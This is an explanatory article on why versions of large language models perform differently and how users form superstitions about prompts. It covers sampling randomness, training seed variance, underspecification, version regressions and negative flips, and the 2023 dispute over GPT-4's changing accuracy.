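# Unexplained performance differences between versions of an AI model, and superstition among users

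## What is a version of a model, and what can make it perform differently?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers replace them with new versions every few months, and users and engineers sometimes find that one version does better or worse than another at some task for reasons nobody can identify. A single version can also seem to change from one day to the next. Some of these differences are real, with causes that range from the model's training to the computers that run it, while others are due to chance. Users can easily confuse the two because they usually see only the answers, and some respond by picking up habits, such as adding a particular phrase to every request.

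A bookkeeper might paste a bank statement into a chatbot on Monday and ask it to sort the payments and point out anything odd. The answer is right, and it catches a bill the client paid twice. On Thursday the bookkeeper sends exactly the same text again and gets an answer that misses the double payment. Quite a lot may have changed in between, but possibly nothing did, because the same model can give both answers.

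### Weights, versions and names

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. A training run sets the weights. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, further training on additional data adapts the model to a purpose, such as answering questions helpfully. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during and at the end of the run. A version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of trained weights that a company releases under a name or a date.

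The name a user sees may or may not identify a single version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID a developer puts in a request, such as claude-opus-5, always refers to the same snapshot. Some older Claude models also had shorter aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which pointed to the newest dated snapshot of that model. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers also lists an alias, gpt-5.6, which sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

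The model behind a name in a chat app can change while the name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, to make its answers easier to read, with fewer bullet points, but kept the name. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags. Someone using o4-mini during that time could have gone from one set of weights to another and back under the same name. Engineers use the term "drift" for a change in behaviour under an unchanged name, whatever the cause.

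### From a request to an answer

The prompt is the text that goes into the model. Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that a token for Claude is about 3.5 English characters. The model then computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Picking the token is called sampling, and it is deliberately random because some randomness makes the writing more varied.

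Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token. A long answer contains hundreds of these picks, and an early one can change everything after it. If Monday's answer opened with a check for repeated amounts and Thursday's happens to open with a table of categories, the rest of each answer builds on its opening.

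Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the variation. Many developers can no longer use that setting. Real Python reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on Claude models released after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 warn that old code which sets a temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5.

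### Where the cause could lie

The bookkeeper's two answers could differ because the company moved the chatbot's name to a new version with different weights on Tuesday. Or the weights could be the same but run on a different serving stack, which is the hardware and software that run the weights and return the output. The harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, its tools and its memory of the conversation, could also have changed. It typically puts a system prompt, which the provider or a developer has written, before the user's message, so one new line in that prompt can affect every conversation.

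Different wording is another possible cause. The bookkeeper sent identical text, but people who retype a request from memory seldom do. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of models on the American law-school admission test, cites earlier work in which minor rewording changed accuracy by several percentage points. Random sampling could also have produced both answers, even if nothing else changed. Finally, the user's judgement may have shifted. A person who skims on Monday and checks line by line on Thursday will find Thursday's answer worse even if the two are equally good.

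Anthropic tells developers that if a previously stable model ID starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the serving infrastructure. It lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic among the parts that can change while the weights stay fixed. This advice is useful once someone has established that the behaviour did change, which takes more than one good answer and one poor one.

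### Three meanings of "unexplained"

People call a change unexplained in very different situations. Often the provider knows the cause and the user does not. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. OpenAI's release note about the change is dated February 4. A user who noticed less thorough answers in January and did not follow the release notes would not have known why.

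In other cases, nobody, including the provider, knows the cause until someone traces it later. During March and April 2026, a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it seem forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and its staff had at first found the wider run of complaints hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Those complaints also had a cause that Anthropic knew about, since it had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on March 4. The public impression that "Claude got worse" can therefore come from both a deliberate change and a bug.

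Nobody finds the cause of some changes. These are hard to document because a company has little reason to publish an investigation that found no cause. A possible example is ChatGPT's voice mode, which in June 2025 occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. OpenAI wrote at the time that it was investigating. Its model release notes through August 2026 give no cause, though the company may have reported one elsewhere, or fixed the fault without reporting it.

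### How large a difference chance can produce

To compare versions, engineers run an evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and look at the share of tasks each version gets right. That share depends partly on luck. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves it, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beside every score. For a success rate p over n independent tries the formula is:

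√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the bookkeeper's request succeeds 60 times in 100. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent.

If one version succeeds in 55 of 100 tries and another in 65, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 7 points. The interval around the ten-point gap runs from roughly −3.5 to +23.5 points. Since it includes zero, the versions may be equally good. At the same two rates, each version would need a little over 180 tries before the interval excluded zero. For a two-point gap near 60 percent, that would take about 4,600 tries per version.

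Hardly any user runs that many tries, and the formula is unreliable for only a handful. If every try succeeds, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small samples, including the Wilson interval. By that method, three successes in three tries are compatible with any true success rate from about 44 percent upward, so a trick that worked three times in a row may actually work only half the time. Even at 100 tries, the simple formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time in the paper's simulations.

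Running many tests is a separate source of false findings. Researchers commonly accept a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Under this rule, comparing two equal things gives a false finding about one time in twenty. Somebody who tests twenty useless phrases should therefore expect one to pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A new release that is neither better nor worse than the old one will likewise appear to have changed on about one evaluation in twenty. An online community of users runs far more than twenty informal tests, and people have more reason to post the ones that came out well.

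Counting every test, including the failures, helps distinguish a real effect from chance. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) compared pasting the whole prompt in twice with using it once. Across 70 combinations of model and task, the doubled prompt did significantly better in 47 and significantly worse in none, using a looser threshold of 10 percent. If doubling did nothing, chance would give about seven significant results, some of them losses, so the effect is clearly real. When the models were asked to think step by step before answering, the doubled prompt won five of 28 comparisons and lost one. Chance would give about three significant results, so any benefit in that setting is small or doubtful.

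### Superstitious behaviour

Suppose that after Thursday's failure the bookkeeper adds "Take a deep breath" to the request, gets a good answer, and keeps the phrase in every request from then on. If the phrase did not cause the improvement, this is superstitious behaviour, meaning an action that a person keeps up because a good result once followed it, though the action did not produce that result. The psychologist B. F. Skinner popularised the term in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), in which he fed hungry birds at fixed intervals regardless of what they did and saw most of them develop rituals. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that the word is often an insult in ordinary speech. The technical sense concerns only whether the action causes the result.

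To find that out, one has to know how often the good result comes without the action. Psychologists call the difference between the success rates with and without the action the contingency. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with an imaginary pill. Of every 100 patients who take the pill, 80 recover, and so do 80 of every 100 who don't. The contingency is zero, even though a patient who takes the pill will very probably recover. If the bookkeeper's request succeeds 60 percent of the time with or without the phrase about a deep breath, the phrase will seem to work three times out of five.

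In *LLM prompt superstitions* (2025), the blogger ava recounts hearing that exact phrase recommended to make a model more thorough, along with speculation that the developers had built in the effect on purpose. The post also describes how a tip can work once and fail the next time. The cause could be bad luck or a new version, or the tip may have suited a different company's chatbot.

Many useless additions to a prompt are not superstitious. A person who types "please" out of politeness, for example, expects nothing from it. Someone may also keep up a ritual while doubting that it helps, so research on the subject, including *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy*, distinguishes superstitious behaviour from superstitious belief.

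An action also isn't superstitious just because the user doesn't know why it works. Pasting a prompt in twice can improve a model's answers, even if it looks like superstition and the user does it only because a colleague swears by it. Many language models process text in one direction, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the prompt is repeated, the opening words of the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. To check whether the extra length was responsible, Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts with full stops instead and found no gain. Not every model benefits from repetition, however. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, doubling the prompt raised the accuracy of a GPT model that answered without reasoning but did nothing for Claude Haiku. A user who switches from that GPT model to Claude Haiku and keeps pasting everything twice,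 because it used to work, is repeating an action that no longer helps.

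## Why do two training runs of the same recipe give different models?

An engineer can train two models with the same program, data and settings and still find that they answer some questions differently. This is more surprising than a trick helping Claude Haiku but not a GPT model, since those come from different companies. Nobody changed anything on purpose between the two training runs, so the gap between the resulting models shows how far two versions can differ through chance in training alone.

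### What the seed decides

A training recipe covers everything an engineer specifies about a run, such as the design of the network, the data and the number of steps, but it leaves some choices to chance. The program sets the starting weights to random numbers and shuffles the data before dividing it into batches. A computer generates these random numbers with a formula, and the seed is the number that starts the formula off. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so changing the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data. Engineers call the resulting spread in performance run-to-run variance.

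Training then repeats one small operation thousands of times. The program measures the network's error on a batch and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce that error. It then shifts every weight slightly that way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each training step adjusts the weights using a gradient, scaled by the learning rate. The gradient depends on the current weights as well as on the batch, so two runs with slightly different weights compute slightly different gradients even from identical data. This can push the weights further apart, which makes the next gradients differ more. If the gap grew by a hypothetical 1 percent per step, it would be a billion times larger after about 2,100 steps.

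The first difference between two runs can be extremely small. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed only a single random bit at the start of training. The finished networks disagreed as much as networks trained from different seeds. Training for longer did not reduce the variation, which was similar for runs of 50 to 2,000 passes through the data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the single-bit experiment and got the same result, although it depended on how long training lasted.

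Earlier studies disagreed about whether the starting weights or the order of the data matters more. Either alone now seems to be enough to produce different models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models that differed only in their seed and averaged their outputs, which helps when the models make different mistakes. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit of varying both.

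### Many solutions fit the same data

This sensitivity matters because a neural network has many good sets of weights, and small differences early in training affect which one it ends up with. A linear model, which makes predictions from weighted sums of its inputs, has one best set of weights, and training always reaches it. When Jordan repeatedly trained a linear model, the standard deviation of its accuracy was below 0.01 percentage points.

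D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data are examples from the same source as the training data that the engineers kept back for testing. For example, if all you know is that x + y = 10, then x = 5 and y = 5 is a perfect solution, and so is x = 1 and y = 9, but x − y is 0 in the first and −8 in the second.

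Other researchers had already noticed that one learning problem can have many good solutions, but D'Amour and colleagues showed how much this matters in systems close to those in real use. They trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with different random starting weights. The networks averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They averaged 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

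The same team ran a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which produced 100 models for judging how similar two sentences are. All of them performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model placed "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.3 in some models and as high as 0.7 in others. An engineer could not have detected this difference from the standard test results.

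Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training photographs, so one would expect every well-trained copy to rely on them. An underspecified procedure produces some copies with a flaw and others without it, so retraining with the same recipe can make the flaw appear or disappear.

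The recipe also affects how much the starting weights influence the finished network. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the overall size of the random starting weights, which is a larger change than a new seed. With one slow-moving training method, every network fitted more than 99.5 percent of its training images, yet accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 percent. With a well-tuned standard recipe, the difference disappeared.

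### When a better score is only luck

A higher test score does not necessarily mean that a run produced a better model. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, changing only the seed. The networks averaged 94.42 percent on the test images, and the highest score was 1.4 points above the lowest. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. Better networks should score higher on both halves, but the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

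The reason is that the networks' mistakes are almost independent of one another. Of all the runs, 36.2 percent classified one particular image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If these outcomes are unrelated, both should come out right in 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0 percent, of the runs. The actual figure was 21.8 percent. A run is therefore like a long series of coin tosses, one for each image, with each coin weighted by how hard its image is. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong and n is the number of images, the variance of the test score is:

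(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Real differences in quality therefore account for very little of the variation, and Jordan estimated their standard deviation at about 0.03 points.

For tests made up of questions with two possible answers, Jordan derived a simpler approximation, in which the variance in scores between runs is the average error rate divided by twice the number of questions. On a test of 1,000 such questions with a 10 percent error rate, changing the seed would typically move the score by √(0.1/2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, even if every run were equally good.

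This kind of variation is harmless to anyone who cares about the average over many questions, but it may matter to someone with one particular question. If a chatbot moves to a retrained model that is equally good on average, a bookkeeper could find that it now misses duplicate payments, while another customer could find that a request that used to fail now works.

Jordan measured several limits of this argument. Networks that trained for only four passes through the data differed in quality, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. So did fine-tuned copies of the larger BERT model, whose training is unstable. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each size, the real differences had a standard deviation of 2.08 points for the large model and 0.21 for the smaller one. Real differences also appeared when the test images were unlike the training images. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet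 photographs, the standard deviation of true quality was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

The sketches fit well with what D'Amour and colleagues found. Their networks' scores on ordinary photographs varied about as much as they would if mistakes were scattered at random, but scores on photographs of objects in unusual settings varied more than that. Nobody has yet explained why unfamiliar material brings out real differences. The pattern matters for chatbots because people ask them for many things that no standard test resembles.

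### Repeated runs of language models

The largest public set of repeated runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds 45 new models to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of open language models. The set has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection of text, and accuracy at each size was mostly consistent across seeds.

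The individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was around 0.5. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly over the options, that would mean two models choose the same option about five times in eight. These small models do no better than guessing on some of the harder tests, so larger ones may agree more often.

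Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, and they were the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the error during training. Their results were therefore probably not just bad luck on the test, and engineers watching the training error would have had a warning.

Larger models show bigger swings on some tasks. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 8 and 9 points on two tests of retrieving facts from a document. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, were fairly stable. Results still varied substantially when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights changed.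 Allen-Zhu was concerned that researchers often present a 2-point gain at this scale as evidence for a better network design, when a new seed could produce the same gain.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found much steadier results with 3-billion-parameter models. Runs with three different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent over ten benchmarks. On a separate grammar test, scores in the category for words such as "ever", which fit only certain sentences, varied much more, from 58.5 percent with one seed to 66.5 percent with another.

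These findings are compatible, because averaging hides variation in the scores on single tasks. If ten task scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point each, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.3 points. A model trained with one seed may be better at retrieving facts and worse at completing sentences than a model trained with another, and the two differences roughly cancel out in the average. A user who only needs facts from documents still experiences the full difference in fact retrieval.

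Some of the variation in single-task scores also comes from the tests themselves. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large swings in measures of gender bias and attributed them to small or poorly made tests rather than real differences between the models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that grammar scores rose and fell even within a single run. They compared two training methods in 12 settings, using either the final checkpoint or an average of the last six. In half of the settings, this choice reversed which method looked better at grammar. A difference that seems to come from the seed may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

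### Fine-tuning can go wrong as a whole

Averaging does not help when a whole run turns out badly. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks fine-tuning models to reason in Greek and comparing the scores of different recipes. They then used one recipe to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba three times, with a different seed each time.

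| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average moved by 7.7 points, more than any effect the researchers had measured from changing the data or the recipe. They had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. One comparison still held because it used 15 separately trained models instead of one run on each side.

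One paper estimates the sampling error of its 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at about twice that. The ratio is very rough because the estimated standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points, comes from only three runs, and the true value could lie anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. At the low end, training would add about as much uncertainty as the choice of questions.

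Most of the fall with seed 43 came from logic, where the score dropped 20.6 points. If the test's three parts (mathematics, common sense and logic) count equally, that drop accounts for almost seven points of the fall in the average. The cause was probably a change in answering habits more than a loss of reasoning ability. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one model, a change of seed cut the share of true statements it recognised from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because it started to answer "unknown" where it had previously answered "true". Its results on false and unknown statements hardly changed.

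Other behaviour barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The steady length is better evidence that a seed can disrupt a model's accuracy without changing its style, because the use of Greek was already at its maximum and had little room to vary.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa-large, on 13 tasks with five seeds each, and found that the seed's effect on accuracy ranged from very small to very large depending on the task. When the task was to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, but two models still disagreed on about 4 percent of the pairs on average. On a small two-choice task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the standard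 deviation was 18 points around an average of 69.6 percent. A spread that wide suggests that some models never learned the task and were close to guessing.

### Is 42 a lucky seed?

Many programmers use 42 as their seed, and Zhou and colleagues describe a common belief that it gives better results than other numbers. They tested this by including 42 among their five seeds, and no seed was consistently better across all 13 tasks. They used only one model and compared the seeds by eye on a chart, but their result agrees with Jordan's finding that a lucky run on one half of a test set has no advantage on the other half.

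It is also hard to see how a seed could be lucky in general, because it only selects a sequence of random numbers. In a network of a different shape, the same sequence fills different weights, and with another dataset it produces a different shuffle. The results of Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how the belief in lucky seeds could arise anyway. Seed 42 beat seed 43 by 7.5 points, and seed 44 did slightly better than 42. Someone who had tried only 42 and 43 might well have kept using 42 for years.

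Training several times and keeping the best result can be sensible. Jordan's results support this practice for the larger BERT model, where runs differ in quality. For the smaller one, the top 15 percent of seeds on one set of questions scored only 0.09 points above average on another. When the method works, the benefit is in the trained weights, so reusing the winning seed for another task is no better than picking one at random. Relying on one seed is common, though. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

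### What is known about the largest models

None of these experiments repeated the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day), mainly because of the cost. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed about 1,136 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) for a single standard run of the 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, and they repeated only the setting on which their conclusions most depended. Large commercial models often train on tens of trillions of tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, but its creators did not release the checkpoints. The makers of frontier models rarely repeat a full run and do not seem to have published such a comparison, so outsiders cannot say how much the results of two training runs of a current Claude or GPT model would differ.

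It is unclear from the evidence on smaller models whether the problem shrinks with scale. Allen-Zhu reports that in early results from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on at least ten times as much data, differences between network designs that random variation had hidden became clear. That suggests chance matters less in bigger runs. But both outliers among the Pythia models were of the largest size, and the 7.7-point swing in the Greek study came from a 35-billion-parameter model. D'Amour and colleagues also found that image networks pretrained on far more data still varied much more on distorted pictures than on ordinary ones.

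Even less is known about reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reviews recent studies of how this stage changes the inside of a model and finds none that compared those changes with the differences between repeated runs. The tools for looking inside a model also depend on chance. The paper cites an experiment in which the features one such tool picked out overlapped by only about 30 percent between seeds, even with identical data.

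When a company releases a new version of a model, it has usually changed the recipe as well as the random choices made in training. Unless it trains with each recipe several times, even its own engineers may be unable to tell whether a weakness came from a decision they made or from chance.

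## Why does a new release do worse at some things the old one did well?

A company usually releases a new version because it scores better overall than the old one. Users may still find that it does worse at a task the old version handled well, which engineers call a regression. Some regressions come from the same random variation that makes two training runs of one recipe differ. Others result from what the company chose to train for, and investigators have traced a few of these to their cause.

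### How many answers an update breaks

If the old version gets a test item right and the new version gets it wrong, the item is a negative flip. A change from wrong to right is a positive flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image recognition at Amazon, defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that go from right to wrong. Together, the two kinds of flip account for the whole change in accuracy:

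new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flips − negative flips

Two versions can therefore have nearly the same score and still disagree on many questions. At Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured this for language models in *MUSCLE*. They took open models and their successors, fine-tuned each pair in the same way for a task, and compared the two models' answers one by one. The positive flips in the table can be calculated from the other three figures.

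| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Common sense (HellaSwag) | 72.74% | 72.91% | 10.27% | 10.44% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | School mathematics | 26.72% | 29.91% | 11.60% | 14.79% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | School mathematics | 24.45% | 33.09% | 8.49% | 17.13% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | School mathematics | 30.02% | 48.18% | 5.88% | 24.04% |

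On the common-sense test, the score barely moved, but about one answer in five changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In mathematics, Llama 2 gained almost nine points and still failed more than a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved. A user who relied on the model for those problems would have had good reason to say it had got worse.

Negative flips can occur even when a model's design and training method stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image networks of the same design that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one network with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2 percent of the images.

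Guessing adds more negative flips. If two models know nothing about a four-option test, the first will guess right a quarter of the time, and the second will then guess wrong on three-quarters of those questions, which makes about 19 percent of the test negative flips. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an estimate of these lucky guesses before counting anything as forgotten.

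Going back to the old version is rarely a good fix when the new one is better overall. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result answers a query. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused a regression of 6.7 percent, while moving back lost 21.8 percent of the judgements the newer model had got right. Those figures are for one prompt. A second prompt for the same task led to much higher regression rates in nearly every model family, so two users can experience the same update quite differently.

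### Training a new version to keep the old answers

Engineers can reduce negative flips by training for it. Distillation, an established technique, trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, but it also passes on the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues modified it to give imitation more weight on the examples the old model had got right. When they retrained a small image network this way, negative flips fell from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, and the error rate hardly changed. Giving those examples more weight in ordinary training reduced negative flips only to 5.72 percent.

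Averaging the outputs of many networks worked even better, with 1.70 percent negative flips. But the combined system had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, so it needed much more computing power to run.

Apple's method, MUSCLE, adapts the idea to language models. Engineers train a small add-on for the new model. Training pulls the add-on towards the old model's prediction on tokens it gets wrong, and towards the new model's on tokens it gets right. For the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on the common-sense test by 40 percent, to 6.10 percent of items, and raised accuracy by more than six points. The method did little when the new model was already far better. On the same test, it slightly increased negative flips for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2.

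Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a new version should keep some of the old version's mistakes if it cannot correct them. A bookkeeper who knows that a chatbot misreads one date format can check those dates by hand. If the next version misreads a different format instead, its score is the same, but the bookkeeper's check no longer catches the errors.

### Why an improvement in one place can cause a loss in another

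A language model uses the same weights for poetry, tax questions and code, and nothing in a training step prevents changes to its answers to questions outside the current batch. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 51 percent and a wrong one 49 percent. A tiny shift in the weights can make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, but the same shift would not do so if the right answer had a probability of 95 percent. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) similarly argues that when engineers add new categories to an image classifier, the right answer's lead over the alternatives shrinks, and previously correct answers can more easily become wrong.

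This explains why flips happen but not which answers will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether signals available while a model answers could predict which questions it would get wrong after an update, and found none that worked everywhere. The best explanation for a given lost answer may be that many small changes to the weights happened to combine to produce a wrong one.

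Training also has competing goals, and the company decides which to favour. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than it should: "I think we just screwed that up." According to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*, Altman said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. It's unclear from this whether training for code damaged the model's prose or the company just spent too little time on the prose.

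Harmon and colleagues looked for such losses in almost 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after further training. They compared the answers to 12 public benchmarks question by question. Training a raw model to follow instructions or to reason step by step greatly improved its mathematics and, especially with reasoning training, its logic. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, but worse for questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less. However, the team found no single factor that explained the gains and losses from heavy reasoning training on models that already followed instructions.

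Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how the models presented their answers. Several models that had trained heavily on code gave the number when a multiple-choice question asked for the letter beside it. Others put the answer inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss it. Such a model may have lost no knowledge, but software that expects a single letter will still mark its answer wrong. The team also ran the models with some randomness in the choice of tokens, which probably caused a few flips that the correction for guessing does not remove.

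Losses in commercial models can also be concentrated in a few kinds of task. *AutoLab* (2026) tested old and new models from four companies on 36 long research and engineering tasks, using the same harness. Three of the new models improved modestly. The fourth, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 0.09 lower on average than Qwen 3.5 Plus. It still did well at developing AI models (0.88), but scored at or near zero on puzzles, system optimisation and programming graphics chips. Because the low scores cover whole categories, a changed habit or a fault seems more likely than bad luck. The comparison cannot show which of the two it was, and it covered only 36 tasks.

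### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known dispute over a regression concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots from that year. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Press reports of the result included Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users took the paper as confirmation of their suspicion that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, which the company denied.

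In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers, which are not prime, and the March version called nearly all of those prime too. The June version called nearly every number composite. On this evidence, GPT-4's default answer had changed, and neither version could test whether a number was prime.

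Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy now fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. A model that answered "no" to almost every question would get about the June score, since being right on 2.4 percent of the primes and nearly all the composites averages about 51 percent.

The March score is harder to reconcile with the objection. If that version still got 97.6 percent of the primes right, it must have got about 70 percent of the composites right, although Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it failed on nearly all of theirs. The two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal which numbers were composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in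 5. The March version could have reached roughly 70 percent by recognising the easy composites and calling every other number prime. Both results would then be correct, though the totals alone are not enough to prove this explanation.

The June version had also stopped showing its work, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. In March, asking for steps had raised accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent, but in June it made almost no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed the change but doubted that the March version's steps had meant much, because it often listed a number's possible factors without dividing by any of them. Chen and colleagues considered its reasoning mostly sound after reading eight examples, seven of which reached the right conclusion. A model with 84 percent accuracy would get about seven of eight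 right whether or not its reasoning was sound, so the count does little to settle the disagreement.

More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between a model's capabilities, which are what it can do under some prompt, and its behaviour, which is what it does with the prompt it gets. Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal and leave most capabilities intact. In the study's programming test, for example, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 percent of the June answers passed, compared with 52 percent in March. GPT-4 had improved at these problems but followed the instruction to return only code less often.

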